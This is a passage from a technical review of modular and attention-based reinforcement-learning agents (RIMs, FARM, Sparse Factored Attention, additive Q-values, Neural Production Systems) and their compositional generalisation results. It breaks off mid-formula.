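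If the other four modules put weights of 0.62, 0.21, 0.48 and 0.30 on the null element, modules 1, 3 and 5 have the lowest weights, so they become active and update while modules 2 and 4 keep their states. Modules 1, 3 and 5 then each read from all five modules. If module 4 last changed when the agent passed a door ten steps ago, module 1 can still retrieve what module 4 stored then. The policy receives all five states concatenated.

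The procedure puts a hard limit only on which modules update. Communication is ordinary soft attention, so the three active modules in the example have 3 × 5 = 15 links, all with nonzero weight. Goyal and colleagues note that these links could also be cut to a few. Without that change, a module can receive information from every other module, and the analysis by Jarvis and colleagues suggests that this is how object-specific details get into a module that should ignore them.

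The choice of active modules depends on the observation and the memory. Goyal and colleagues also tried giving the selection step the instruction, the previous action and the reward. Preliminary Atari scores improved, but the main version leaves out these extra inputs.

### Results in reinforcement learning

In one BabyAI experiment, the agent had to retrieve a particular object from among distractors, and at test time there were distractors that had never appeared in training. With familiar distractors, the RIMs agent was perfect and the LSTM agent struggled. With new ones, the RIMs agent made some mistakes but still did far better than the LSTM agent.

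This sounds similar to finding a blue ball for the first time, but the new objects were ones the agent had to ignore. There may also have been no words to recombine. The appendix describes this experiment's tasks as mazes in which the goal input is the agent's distance from the goal position, and it calls the pick-up action irrelevant.

For Atari, Goyal and colleagues replaced the LSTM in a standard PPO agent with six modules, of which four or five were active, and changed no other settings. Across the 41 games they tabulate, the modular agent scored higher on 35, lower on five and the same on Pong. Some differences were large. The modular agent scored 21,040 on Asterix against the LSTM's 3,090, but only 1,800 on Kangaroo against 13,000. Each agent was trained and scored on the same game, so these results measure learning rather than generalisation to new games. In a preliminary transfer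 test, after training on three games, the modular agent had an advantage on 9 of 12 others and the LSTM on 3.

The most informative experiment is an imitation task with Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The agents learned from rendered images of an expert's runs and were tested with noise added to the runner's joints.

| Agent | Reward without noise | Reward with noise |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5,400 | 2,500 |
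| Six modules, three active | 5,300 | 3,800 |
| Six modules, all active | 5,500 | 2,700 |
| Modules without input attention | 5,400 | 3,200 |

With all six modules active, the agent did only slightly better than the LSTM, and the difference is within the reported spread. So dividing the memory contributed little by itself, and most of the benefit came from leaving half of the modules idle. This supports sparse activation as a protection against noise, but does not show that it helps an agent follow new instructions.

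### How much of the gain comes from having several modules?

RIMs use attention as well as being modular, and the paper's ablations suggest that attention accounts for much of their advantage over an LSTM. In the copying task, a network reads ten digits, waits through a run of blanks and then reproduces the digits. After training with 50 blanks and testing with 200, an LSTM with 600 units had an error of 3.56, and RIMs had an error of 0.00. But a version with a single module and no input attention had an error of only 0.2. A single module has nothing to compete with, and it differs from an LSTM in that it can attend to its own state. Without input attention, versions with two, five and six modules did worse than the single module, with errors between 0.7 and 2.9.

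Mittal, Lamb and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared the components more systematically. Their networks classified images fed in one pixel at a time, and were tested at higher resolutions than in training. On small photographs at twice the training resolution, a plain LSTM classified 32.2% correctly, a two-layer LSTM with attention 40.0%, and RIMs 40.1%. On handwritten digits at the highest resolution, the figures were 25.2%, 31.0% and 38.1%. A second layer plus attention thus accounts for nearly all of the advantage of RIMs over the plain LSTM on the photographs, and a little under half of it on the digits. Adding layers and top-down connections to RIMs raised accuracy further, to 52.2% on the photographs and 51.4% on the digits.

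A similar question arises for mixtures of experts, layers of parallel modules ("experts") with a learned rule for dividing the input among them. Earlier work found that an Atari agent benefited from more parameters when it had such a layer but got worse when an ordinary layer was enlarged, and attributed this to structured sparsity. Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), in *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL*, tested this explanation by replacing several experts with a single scaled-up expert. Performance was about the same, both on the 20 games of the earlier work and on the full set of 60.

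They traced most of the gain to how the layer receives its input. The standard agent flattens the output of its convolutional network into one long list of numbers, while the expert layer receives a set of vectors, one for each location in the image. Giving an ordinary agent these vectors, without any experts, was enough for a significant improvement. Scrambling the output before splitting it up gave the worst results of the schemes they tried, presumably because it destroyed the spatial layout. But DQN, an older agent, benefited little from one expert or from four.

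Sokar and colleagues trained these agents on one game at a time and did not test unseen goals. Their result still matters for papers about goals because it shows how a modular architecture can beat a baseline for a reason unrelated to modularity. A fair test needs a control that has one large module and is otherwise identical.

### Fast modules and slow attention

Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, kept the RIMs architecture and changed how it learns. The parameters fall into two groups, θ_M for the modules and θ_A for the two attention mechanisms, which determine which modules become active and what they read from each other. Training alternates between two loops:

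- In the fast loop, θ_A stays fixed. The agent updates the parameters of whichever modules are active, using several short stretches of experience.
- In the slow loop, θ_M stays fixed. The agent strings several episodes together and updates θ_A, with gradients that reach back over four times as many steps.

The idea is that the skills needed may change from moment to moment, while the way they fit together is more stable. Madan and colleagues call this meta-learning, although it is a simple form because the slow loop does not differentiate through the fast loop's updates. The part of the network that outputs actions learns in the fast loop, and the part that predicts future reward learns in the slow loop.

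Both loops use PPO, which keeps each policy update small. PPO compares how likely the new policy is to take an action with how likely the old policy was, and stops rewarding changes beyond a set ratio. With a limit of 20%, for example, making a good action 50% more likely is rewarded no more than making it 20% more likely.

The agents had five modules with three active, as in the worked example above, and received a colour image and an instruction. On a range of MiniGrid and BabyAI tasks, such as going to a named object or putting one object near another, the meta-learned modules needed fewer frames than an LSTM or ordinary RIMs. The advantage was larger on the harder tasks.

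### Larger door-and-key rooms

To test zero-shot transfer, Madan and colleagues used a task in which the agent finds a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal on the other side. They trained on the smallest version and tested on larger ones. These are the success rates:

| Test environment | Meta-learned modules | LSTM | Same modules, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
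| Largest | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

This table is evidence against the claim that modularity alone helps. The modular network with ordinary training did worse than the LSTM at both sizes and almost never succeeded at the largest size. The division into modules did not by itself produce the 0.47.

The table does not show whether modules help once they learn at the right speed, because the full method adds both modules and two-speed training. Separating their effects takes four agents, and the table lacks an LSTM with two-speed training. Madan and colleagues did train such an agent, and it learned faster than the ordinary LSTM, but they do not report its success in the larger rooms. If it had also reached 0.47, the modules would have contributed nothing to transfer. An earlier workshop paper, *Meta Attention Networks* (Madan, Ke and colleagues, 2020), shows the full method ahead of the two-speed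 LSTM on a "go to the object" level, but it compares learning speed on the training task.

The workshop paper's version of the transfer table has somewhat different numbers. As difficulty rose, the meta-learned modules had success rates of 0.88, 0.76 and 0.45, and the LSTM had 0.69, 0.39 and 0.10. On the hardest level, the two papers report the same ranking and similar modular scores, but the LSTM's score is nearly twice as high in one as in the other. Neither table gives the variation between runs, so a difference of 0.1 is weak evidence. A drop from 0.19 to 0.02 is harder to dismiss, though a replication would be useful.

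On the largest rooms, the meta-learned agent earned a mean reward of 0.45 with a success rate of 0.47, or about 0.96 per success. Under the usual reward formula, this means a successful episode took roughly 5% of the allowed steps. The agent usually either solved the room quickly or did not solve it at all, so a longer time limit would probably not have helped much.

The other ablations support parts of the design. Updating only the active modules in the fast loop worked much better than updating all of them. Swapping the roles, so that attention learned fast and the modules slowly, did poorly. Madan and colleagues also found that using a single loop, with a smaller learning rate for attention, slowed learning. These experiments measured training speed and performance on the training tasks, so they do not fill the gap in the transfer table.

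### Attention to features instead of locations

Carvalho, Lampinen and colleagues (2021), in *Feature-Attending Recurrent Modules for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the trouble with RIMs comes from how their modules read the image. RIMs use spatial attention, which gives each location a weight and averages the contents. If a room has one ball on the far left and one on the far right, and a module gives each a weight of one half, the average of their positions is the middle of the room, where there is no ball.

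Their architecture, FARM, uses feature attention instead. Let Z be a table with one row for each location and one column for each feature, such as "round" or "moving left". Module j reads

u_j = ( Z W₁ ⊙ σ(W_j q_j) ) W₂

where q_j combines the module's previous state with the last action and reward, σ squashes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each column by its own coefficient. A module can thus turn "round" up and "moving left" down everywhere at once, and the layout of the room survives. This is close to FiLM, except that the coefficients come from the module's own memory and each module has its own set. The features also carry information about recent motion, because the image encoder is recurrent.

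The modules in FARM do not compete for the input. They all update at every step, and they exchange information through soft attention much as RIMs do. FARM is modular, but it is not sparse in the sense of having few active modules.

Carvalho and colleagues ran three main tests comparing FARM with an LSTM, RIMs and AAA, an agent with spatial attention but a single memory. All four had about the same number of parameters.

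In Ballet, several dancers perform one after another, then an instruction names a dance and the agent has to go to the dancer that performed it. Colours and shapes are random, so only the movement identifies the target. Agents trained with two or four dancers and were tested with eight, which lengthened the performance from 208 steps to 464. With eight dancers, only FARM did better than chance (12.5%). In the ablations, either multiple modules or feature attention was enough on its own to learn the task.

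In a 3D room, the agent followed instructions such as "toothbrush on bed". It practised some pairings of object and support in a large room with distractors, and others only in a small room without any. The test used the second group of pairings in the large room. FARM succeeded about 60% of the time on one set of test pairings and 80% on the other, and outperformed the alternatives. Most of the benefit came from having several modules, and feature attention added a little.

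In KeyBox, the agent walks down a hallway to fetch a key that matches the colour of a box. Agents trained on hallways of up to 10 sections and were tested on hallways of 20 and 30. In the crowded version, with two distractors per section, FARM beat AAA by about 20% and RIMs by about 30%. In a more open version, RIMs and the LSTM never got above 30%, while FARM beat AAA at 20 sections and tied with it at 30.

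In KeyBox, a memory of four or eight modules did significantly better than one large module, with about 8 million parameters in each case. Sokar and colleagues showed that this control for size is necessary. The KeyBox result is the best evidence in this line of work that dividing the memory helps an agent generalise. RIMs, which also divide the memory, did poorly on the same test. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that spatial attention cancelled out the benefit of the modules.

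They also found a task on which RIMs did best, a BabyAI level with instructions to place one object next to another, with at most two distractors in training and 11 in the test. RIMs succeeded about 80% of the time, and FARM and the LSTM about 70%. This fits the original BabyAI result, where RIMs were good at ignoring distractors. The ranking of architectures therefore depends on the test. This was the only one of these comparisons in BabyAI, and FARM did no better than an LSTM on it.

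### What the modules do inside a trained agent

If modules help because each one specialises, their roles should be identifiable. Goyal and colleagues tested this in a network that predicts the movement of bouncing balls. They gave each of six modules its own horizontal strip of the image and allowed four to be active at once. Early in training, the active modules tended to be those whose strips contained a ball. Later this correlation weakened, while the predictions improved. They suggest that the network no longer needed to attend to balls whose paths it could predict.

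Madan and colleagues examined 20 episodes of a memory task in which the agent sees an object, walks down a hallway and must choose the matching object at a fork. Module 2 was always active near the fork and module 5 was always active just before the goal. This could reflect specialisation, but it would also happen if those modules were active nearly all the time. Three of the five modules are active at each step, so a module is active 60% of the time on average, and in at least one other environment some modules were consistently more active than the rest. No module was idle throughout, so there was no complete collapse.

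They then switched off active modules at random. Over 20 episodes, the agent took a total of 192 frames with all three active modules, 243 with two and 2,179 with one. The agent therefore relies on its active modules, but it takes only about a quarter longer after losing one, compared with about 11 times as long after losing two. If each module did a distinct and necessary job, losing the first should slow the agent more. The figures fit modules whose functions overlap, so that the remaining ones can partly compensate for a loss. A useful comparison would be to switch off a third and then two thirds of the units in an ordinary LSTM.

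Some networks can lose far more of their modules with little effect. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed active experts from OLMoE, a language model that uses eight experts per word fragment in each layer. In the layers tested from the first to the tenth, removing seven of the eight raised the model's loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. The increase was large only in the last layer tested, at 0.431 nats. OLMoE is not an agent, and its other layers can compensate for a damaged one in ways that a single recurrent memory cannot. But the result shows that a network can have many active modules and few important ones. Sokar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about experts in Atari agents. Giving every expert enough capacity to process the whole input hardly changed performance, which suggests that the experts had not specialised in parts of it.

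FARM's modules respond to different events. Over 2,000 KeyBox episodes, one module was especially active when the agent picked up the right key and another when it dropped a wrong one. A network with random weights had no such pattern. But most events involved several modules, and the activity of pairs of modules that rose and fell together during one event changed in opposite directions during another. Carvalho and colleagues interpret this as a shared code, like a word vector in which each number contributes to many meanings. FARM did better in the hallways without anything close to one module per mechanism.

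Stronger specialisation can come without better performance, as it did in Rossigneux and Haroun's image classifiers. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a language-model agent trained on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, with small add-on networks as experts. With four experts, success rose by 7.7 percentage points over the baseline. A single shared add-on accounted for 2.2 of these points, which leaves 5.5 for having several experts. Six experts did worse than two (85.9% against 91.4%), which the paper attributes to splitting about 3,500 training tasks too finely. The method also needed two penalties, one to keep the experts different and one to keep them all in use. Without them, the experts or the mechanism that chooses among them collapsed.

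### Which of these tests involve new combinations?

The tests differ in what was new, and most of them changed the amount of something.

| Test | What was new at test time |
|---|---|
| RIMs, BabyAI | unfamiliar distractors |
| RIMs, Half-Cheetah | noise in the joints |
| Meta-learned modules, door and key | a larger room |
| FARM, Ballet | more dancers, so a longer wait |
| FARM, KeyBox | a longer hallway with more distractors |
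| FARM, BabyAI | more distractors |
| FARM, 3D room | a known pairing in a known kind of room, but not seen together |

In Hupkes and colleagues' terms, the door-and-key, Ballet and KeyBox tests measure productivity. They are legitimate tests of generalisation, since an agent that fails in a bigger room is not much use. But an agent can pass them while storing every instruction as a whole phrase, the strategy that fails on the blue ball.

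The 3D room comes closest to testing systematicity, since the agent has to combine what it learned about a pairing with what it learned about crowded rooms. Even there, the agent had already practised every instruction, and no test in the table uses a goal that is made of familiar words but was held out of training.

Robot control offers a cleaner test of new combinations, though here the parts are limbs. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) trained a controller on 100 simulated robots and tested it on 70 others with different arrangements of up to 12 limbs. Giving the modular controllers a recurrent memory made them much better on the unseen robots. The strongest baseline was also modular, so the result is evidence for memory more than for modules. The designers also knew in advance that a robot consists of limbs, whereas RIMs and FARM have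 to discover the parts themselves.

Even a perfect division of labour would not guarantee success on new instructions. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) considers a policy in which an oracle always knows which stage of a task the agent has reached, and the controller receives only the instruction for that stage. Suppose the agent has learned to open a door after fetching a key, and now has to open it after moving a box. The right module receives the same instruction as before. But the box may now be in front of the door, and the module has never had to open a door with a box in the way.

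## Does linking each word to only a few object attributes help?

Spilsbury and Ilin (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity*, tested agents on goals held out of training, which had not been done for the recurrent agents. Their method, Sparse Factored Attention, limits the links between single words and single attributes, so that "red" can affect only how the agent treats an object's colour. It does not use competing modules.

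### Scoring a cell one attribute at a time

The core of the agent is a goal finder, which gives every cell of the grid a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the instruction. It rests on two assumptions. Words describe properties of objects rather than whole objects, so the network keeps a cell's colour and type in separate vectors and never mixes them. And a word should match no more attributes than necessary. For the cell in row j and column k, the score is

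S(s, g)_jk = Π_q σ( α Σ_w ĉ_jkq · ĝ_w + β )

Here s is the state of the grid, g is the instruction and q runs over the factors, colour and type. The vector ĉ_jkq represents the cell's value for that factor, for instance red, and ĝ_w represents the word w. Both have length 1, so their dot product lies between −1 and 1. The numbers α and β are the same for all cells, factors and words. The sigmoid σ maps each factor's total to between 0 and 1, and the product over factors works like a logical "and".

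For example, an agent might be told to "go to the red ball" in a room with a red ball, a red key and a blue ball. Suppose the word "red" has a dot product of 1 with the colour red, "ball" has a dot product of 1 with the type ball, and all other pairs have 0. If α is 5.89 and β is −2.94 (invented values), a factor that matches a word scores 0.95 and a factor that matches none scores 0.05.

| Object | Colour score | Type score | Product |
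|---|---|---|---|
| red ball | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| red key | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| blue ball | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The words "go", "to" and "the" add nothing. No parameter in the network represents "red ball" as a whole, so a new combination is no harder than a familiar one.

This works only if the dot products between unrelated words and attributes are near 0. If "ball" had a dot product of 0.5 with the colour blue, the blue ball's colour score would rise to 0.5 and its product to 0.48. Negative links are also harmful, since a dot product of −0.5 between "ball" and the colour red would lower the red ball's own score from 0.90 to 0.48.

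Spilsbury and Ilin therefore add an L1 penalty to the training loss:

λ ‖Ê_c Ê_wᵀ‖₁

The expression inside the bars is a table of the dot products between every attribute value and every word, and the penalty is the sum of their absolute values multiplied by a constant λ. The instructions use 13 words ("go", "to", "the", "a", six colours and three types). Ignoring walls and empty cells, there are nine attribute values (the colours and types), so the table has 117 entries, of which nine are nonzero in a perfect table. Because the penalty applies to the whole table and not to the scores of the cells in view, it also shrinks links between pairs that never occur together in training, and it does not depend on how often each object appears.

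### Finding the goal without labels

The demonstrations contain observations and actions but don't mark the goal cell. Spilsbury and Ilin first trained the goal finder and the planner together and found that the results depended heavily on the random initial weights. They then trained the goal finder separately, using a discriminator, a network that predicts whether a state matches an instruction.

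At the end of a successful demonstration, the agent is facing the goal. The discriminator uses this fact:

D(s, g) = Σ_jk M(s)_jk · S(s, g)_jk

The mask M is a small convolutional network that gives each cell a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It should learn to put all the weight on the cell in front of the agent. If it does, D is that cell's goal score, which in the example is 0.90 when the agent faces the red ball and 0.05 when it faces the blue one.

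For each pair of training examples, Spilsbury and Ilin draw two demonstrations of one instruction and one of another. The discriminator should output 1 for a final state that matches the instruction and 0 for one that does not. They occasionally replace the non-matching final state with an earlier state from the same demonstration, so the network also trains on states that satisfy no instruction.

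A wrong output can come from the mask or from the goal finder, and the loss alone does not show which one caused it. A second loss therefore compares what the mask selects in two final states. The selections should be similar if the instruction was the same and dissimilar otherwise. The labels are somewhat noisy, because "go to a red key" and "go to the red key" count as different goals.

### Spreading value over the grid

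Once the agent has goal scores, it still has to find a route. Its planner adapts a method called MVProp, which Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018), in *Value Propagation Networks*, developed for navigation in grids. Each cell starts with its reward r, here the goal score, and then repeatedly updates its value v from its neighbours n:

v_jk ← max( v_jk, max_n [ r_jk + p_jk (v_n − r_jk) ] )

The network computes p_jk from the cell's contents, and it is near 1 for open floor and near 0 for a wall. If the goal has a value of 0.90 and the empty floor around it has r = 0 and p = 0.9, the cells one, two and three steps away get values of 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66. The agent reaches the goal by moving to cells with higher and higher values.

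MVProp spreads only positive rewards. Nardelli and colleagues added this restriction because earlier planners of this type could represent an obstacle as a penalty for entering a cell. In a small grid, that penalty is larger than the total penalty for walking around the obstacle. In a larger grid, the detour can have the larger penalty, and the planner then wrongly chooses a path through the obstacle.

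In BabyAI, the best action also depends on which way the agent is facing. Spilsbury and Ilin therefore feed the spread values, the goal scores and the observation to another convolutional network, which estimates a value for each action. They train this network to predict the returns of the expert's demonstrations, and add a penalty that lowers the values of actions the expert did not take, because the network overestimated them without it.

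### Fifty demonstrations against 2,500

The test used BabyAI's GoToLocal level, in which the agent must go to a named object in a single room. Spilsbury and Ilin showed the agent the whole 8 by 8 grid instead of the usual partial view, because planning over hidden cells is hard. The agent has 64 steps to face the object and choose "done". Choosing "done" in front of the wrong object ends the episode without a reward, so the agent cannot succeed by trying each object in turn.

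They held out six combinations: red ball, purple ball, green box, grey box, blue key and yellow key. Each colour therefore appears in training with two of the three types, as in the split that Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues later used. The "red ball" in the worked example is one of the held-out goals.

The two baselines were a FiLM network, similar to the *BabyAI 1.1* agent but without its memory, and a Transformer. All the agents learned by behaviour cloning (imitating an optimal expert) for 70,000 steps. Spilsbury and Ilin varied the number of demonstrations and used ten random initialisations for each setting.

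On familiar goals, the modular agent trained on 50 demonstrations per goal succeeded about as often as the baselines did at their peak, which took about 2,500 demonstrations per goal. It kept this level on held-out goals. Both baselines did worse there, although the Transformer still did fairly well with many demonstrations. Spilsbury and Ilin report totals of 900 and 45,000 demonstrations, based on 18 training goals. However, their split leaves 24 training instructions, since each of the 12 combinations occurs with both "a" and "the", so the totals should probably be 1,200 and 60,000. Either way, the modular agent needed a fiftieth of the data.

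The agent remained efficient but did somewhat worse with an ordinary convolutional network in place of the planner, so most of the gain seems to come from the goal finder.

The method saves demonstrations but not computation. The goal finder trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 1,024, or about 205 million examples, which the discriminator makes by recombining the same few demonstrations. Each baseline trained on 70,000 batches of 32, or about 2.2 million examples. Spilsbury and Ilin acknowledge the extra computation and that they chose the number of training steps by judgement. A more serious problem is that the baselines never trained with the discriminator, so the factor of 50 combines the effects of the architecture and the training method.

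### Sparsity alone, factors alone and both

The ablation avoids this problem because Spilsbury and Ilin trained five different goal finders with the same discriminator. They measured a soft F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When there is one goal cell, precision is that cell's share of the total score, and recall is its score.

| Goal finder | Familiar combinations | Held-out combinations |
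|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Sparse attention, attributes joined | 0.974 | 0.069 |
| Factored attention, no penalty | 0.891 | 0.739 |
| Transformer | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Sparse Factored Attention | 0.951 | 0.951 |

Soft F1 differs from success rate because it can fall below 1 even when the goal cell scores highest. In the red ball example, the goal cell gets 0.90, the other two objects get 0.05 each, and the remaining 61 cells get 0.0025 each if neither factor matches. Precision is then 0.78 and recall 0.90, which gives a soft F1 of 0.84. The 0.951 on familiar goals is therefore compatible with perfect choices.

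The sparse model without separate factors failed almost completely on held-out goals. It joins each object's colour and type vectors into one vector before comparing them with the words, so its table has separate entries for "blue" with the blue key and "blue" with the blue ball. The penalty shrinks any entry that the training data give no reason to keep. Blue keys are never goals in training, so this includes the links between them and "blue" or "key". The penalty did produce fewer links, but when Spilsbury and Ilin inspected the learned tables, they found very little weight on these ones, which the held-out goals needed.

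Factored attention without the penalty has the opposite weakness. Its table has the right entries but also stray links that differ between random initialisations, such as one between the word "box" and the colour yellow. The split encourages this link. Green and grey boxes are held out, leaving boxes in four colours. A quarter of the training instructions about boxes concern yellow ones, while only a sixth of all training instructions concern yellow objects. This makes "box" weak evidence for yellow, much like the Ferrari logo in the example of Jarvis and colleagues.

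The Transformer, which has neither bias, did better on held-out goals than models with only one of them. But its results varied a lot between initialisations, while those of Sparse Factored Attention hardly did. The scores leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs and are averaged over ten dataset sizes, so they do not show how often a method fails badly or how well the Transformer does with the largest datasets.

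### What the method takes for granted

The method's most fragile point is its reliance on BabyAI's separate numbers for colour and type, which camera images do not provide.

*Independent Density Estimation for Compositional Generalization* (Liu and Cao, 2025) measures how much this separation matters, using a related method. For each word and each feature of an object, a small network predicts a mean and a spread. After training, the spread for "red" is small for colour and large for shape, and the reverse is true for "ball". To interpret "red ball", the method averages the two words' predictions for each feature, giving most of the weight to the word with the smaller spread, and selects the object closest to the result. Words thus become linked to few attributes without an L1 penalty.

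On BabyAI objects, with nine held-out descriptions such as "blue ball" and "yellow key", the method selected the right object every time. A baseline modelled on CLIP, OpenAI's system for matching images with text, was right 68.8% of the time. It compares one vector for the whole phrase with one for the object. On objects from AI2-THOR, a simulated home, the method was right 100% of the time and the baseline 57.9%. The task was only to select an object from a list, without moving around.

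Liu and Cao then rotated the feature vectors of a toy dataset so that each number mixed several attributes. Accuracy fell as the angle approached 45 degrees and recovered towards 90 degrees, where each number again mostly reflected a single attribute. They also tested their method on rendered images of single coloured shapes, using a network that learns compact features from the images without labels. It was right on 99% of held-out combinations, but CLIP was right on 97% without training on these images, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

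Even with separate attributes, training has to include enough combinations of them. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* proves that if the representation is a sum of one part per attribute, two combinations for each value of each attribute are enough for perfect generalisation. This 2025 study also found that more varied combinations helped, but more images of the same combinations did not. Spilsbury and Ilin's split gives each colour exactly two types, so it only just satisfies the two-combination condition. They expected other splits of the same kind to give similar results, but tested only one.

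Their method has further restrictions:

- It cannot handle compound goals such as "go to the red ball, then the blue box", because the discriminator needs final states that each belong to one instruction.
- The planner needs the whole grid in view and assumes that each action leaves the agent in the same cell or moves it to an adjacent one. This suits MiniGrid, but not a robot arm.
- The agent learns by imitating optimal demonstrations and has no way to learn from reward.
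- All the results come from a single BabyAI level.

A fixed table of words and attributes would also handle relative words poorly, because whether an object is "small" depends on what else is in the room.

Others have relaxed some of these restrictions. Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues used learned rules in BabyAI, where the agent saw only part of its environment and learned from reward. Several gSCAN models separate finding the goal from planning.

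### The later work on generated demonstrations

Spilsbury and Ilin did not develop the sparse model further in their next paper on the subject, *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023). That paper took it as established that an ordinary Transformer can find objects with unseen combinations of attributes, and its own baseline supports this. After training on about 360,000 gSCAN demonstrations, a plain Transformer succeeded on 96% of episodes where the goal was a red square, a combination that was never a goal in training.

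This does not contradict the 2022 results, since Spilsbury and Ilin had already noted that Transformers can generalise given a lot of data. But it does limit what one can claim for sparse links. They reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but ordinary networks can also solve the problem with enough demonstrations.

The 2023 paper concentrates on a different problem, where the agent has to produce a new sequence of actions, such as pulling an object while spinning after practising each separately. The plain Transformer succeeded 22% of the time. Spilsbury and colleagues generated up to 16 related instructions for the same room, used a second Transformer to work out the actions for them, and supplied these examples along with the new instruction. Success rose to 80%. A better goal finder would not have helped, because the difficulty lies in the actions and not in identifying the object.

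### Splitting an action's value into a sum

The same principle can apply to actions, and to an agent that learns from reward. In *Learning Compositional Tasks from Language Instructions*, Logeswaran, Carvalho and Lee (2023) trained an agent to pick up, place and slice objects in an AI2-THOR kitchen. Crowd workers wrote five descriptions, averaging 12 words, for each of 35 tasks, so the instructions vary much more than BabyAI's.

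The agent uses Q-learning. It estimates the action value Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s, and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Some actions move the agent or its view. The others combine one of seven interactions b, such as "slice", with a nearby object o.

The agent works through an instruction one subgoal at a time. It uses the number of subgoals it has completed to decide, through attention, which words matter now, and these words give a vector t. This vector then attends to the nearby objects, which gives a second vector v. With e for the features of the camera image, Logeswaran and colleagues compared two ways to compute the value of an interaction:

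Q_full(s, (b, o)) = f(b, o | e, t, v)

Q_add(s, (b, o)) = f_act(b | e, t, v) + f_obj(o | t)

The full version has a separate output for every pair of interaction and object. The additive version has one score for each interaction and one for each object, and adds the two. Suppose the current subgoal is to slice the lettuce, and the scores are 0.6 for "slice", 0.1 for "pick up", 0.3 for the lettuce and 0 for an apple (again invented). The total is then 0.9 for slicing the lettuce, 0.6 for slicing the apple and 0.4 for picking up the lettuce. Slicing apples and picking up lettuces in training gives an agent reason to learn all four scores. In the full version, the output for slicing the lettuce never led to a reward in training.

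A sum cannot express "and" as a product does, so the 0.6 for slicing the wrong object is too high. This does not matter when the agent only compares interactions, because the right pair still scores highest. It could matter when the lettuce is out of reach and the agent must choose between slicing the apple and walking on. The vector v probably helps here, since it indicates whether a suitable object is nearby.

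The agents trained on the ten pick-up tasks first and then on 15 longer tasks. Logeswaran and colleagues held out ten others, in two groups. In one, the objects are a new combination, such as "place potato in plate" after training on potatoes in pans and apples on plates. In the other, the interaction and the object are a new combination. For example, the agent has picked up lettuces and sliced other things, and now has to slice a lettuce. These are the success rates, all for descriptions that did not occur in training:

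| Agent | Familiar tasks | New pair of objects | New interaction and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gated attention | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Full action value | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Additive, without v | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Additive | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The full and additive versions of the agent are otherwise identical, which makes the comparison unusually clean. Their success rates are almost equal on familiar tasks (85% and 87%), but on the hardest test the additive version succeeds 91% of the time and the full version 34%. The table does not include the variation between runs, and each test group has only five tasks. The additive version did better on new tasks than on familiar ones, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little, but the 57-point gap is probably too large to dismiss.

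The setup gave the agent a good deal of help. A perfect object recogniser identified everything in view, all the tasks took place in one kitchen, and the agent received a reward for each correct interaction as well as for finishing the task. It needs these rewards to count completed subgoals, so it presumably depends on them at test time too.

### When a sum is the wrong shape

In *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023) prove that an action value is exactly a sum of terms, one for each part of the action, if the problem amounts to several independent problems running in parallel, each with its own part of the action, and their rewards add up. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With seven interactions and ten objects, the sum has 16 free values to learn per state instead of 70, so the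 estimates vary less when data are scarce.

However, the sum leaves out interactions between the parts. Suppose two drugs each improve a patient's outcome by 1 when given alone, but by only 0.5 when given together. The best additive fit to the four options (neither drug, either one, or both) gives 0.375 for neither, 0.625 for each drug alone and 0.875 for both. It therefore ranks giving both drugs highest, although either one alone is better. If the drugs together improved the outcome by 1.5, the fit would still be inaccurate, but it would correctly rank giving both highest.

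*An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (2024) argues that summing the values of an action's parts is a reasonable approximation when the parts depend only weakly on each other, and adds that full independence may be rare in practice. In *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the theory of causal effects to derive conditions under which the estimates are unbiased. They report better sample efficiency on control tasks and on sepsis treatment data.

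Interactions and objects depend on each other in a kitchen, since one can slice bread but not a pan. But the agent is never told to slice a pan in Logeswaran and colleagues' tests, so the missing term for this dependence can rarely cause a mistake.

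## Do learned rules applied to pairs of entities help?

A sum of separate scores, like the one Logeswaran and colleagues used in their kitchen environment, leaves out how two things affect each other. Many events in a grid world involve exactly two things, such as a key opening a door, a wall blocking the agent, or a ball landing next to a box. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) built a network around such pairs in *Neural Production Systems*. The network has one vector for each entity and a small set of learned rules, and it updates an entity by applying one rule to that entity and one partner. The name comes from cognitive science, where a production system models thinking as a collection of if-then rules.

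Each rule has a key vector, which determines when the rule applies, and a small neural network, which computes the resulting change. The rules are the modules, but unlike the modules of RIMs, they have no memory. Information about a ball is stored in the ball's vector, separately from the rules for how things change, so the network can apply a rule it learned from key objects to a ball.

### Picking a rule and a partner

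Let V_p be the vector of entity p, R_i the key vector of rule i, and f_i the network of rule i. An update has three steps.

1. The entity picks a rule: r = argmax_i [ (V_p W^q) · (R_i W^k) + γ_i ]
2. The entity picks a partner: c = argmax_j [ (V_p U^q) · (V_j U^k) + γ_j ]
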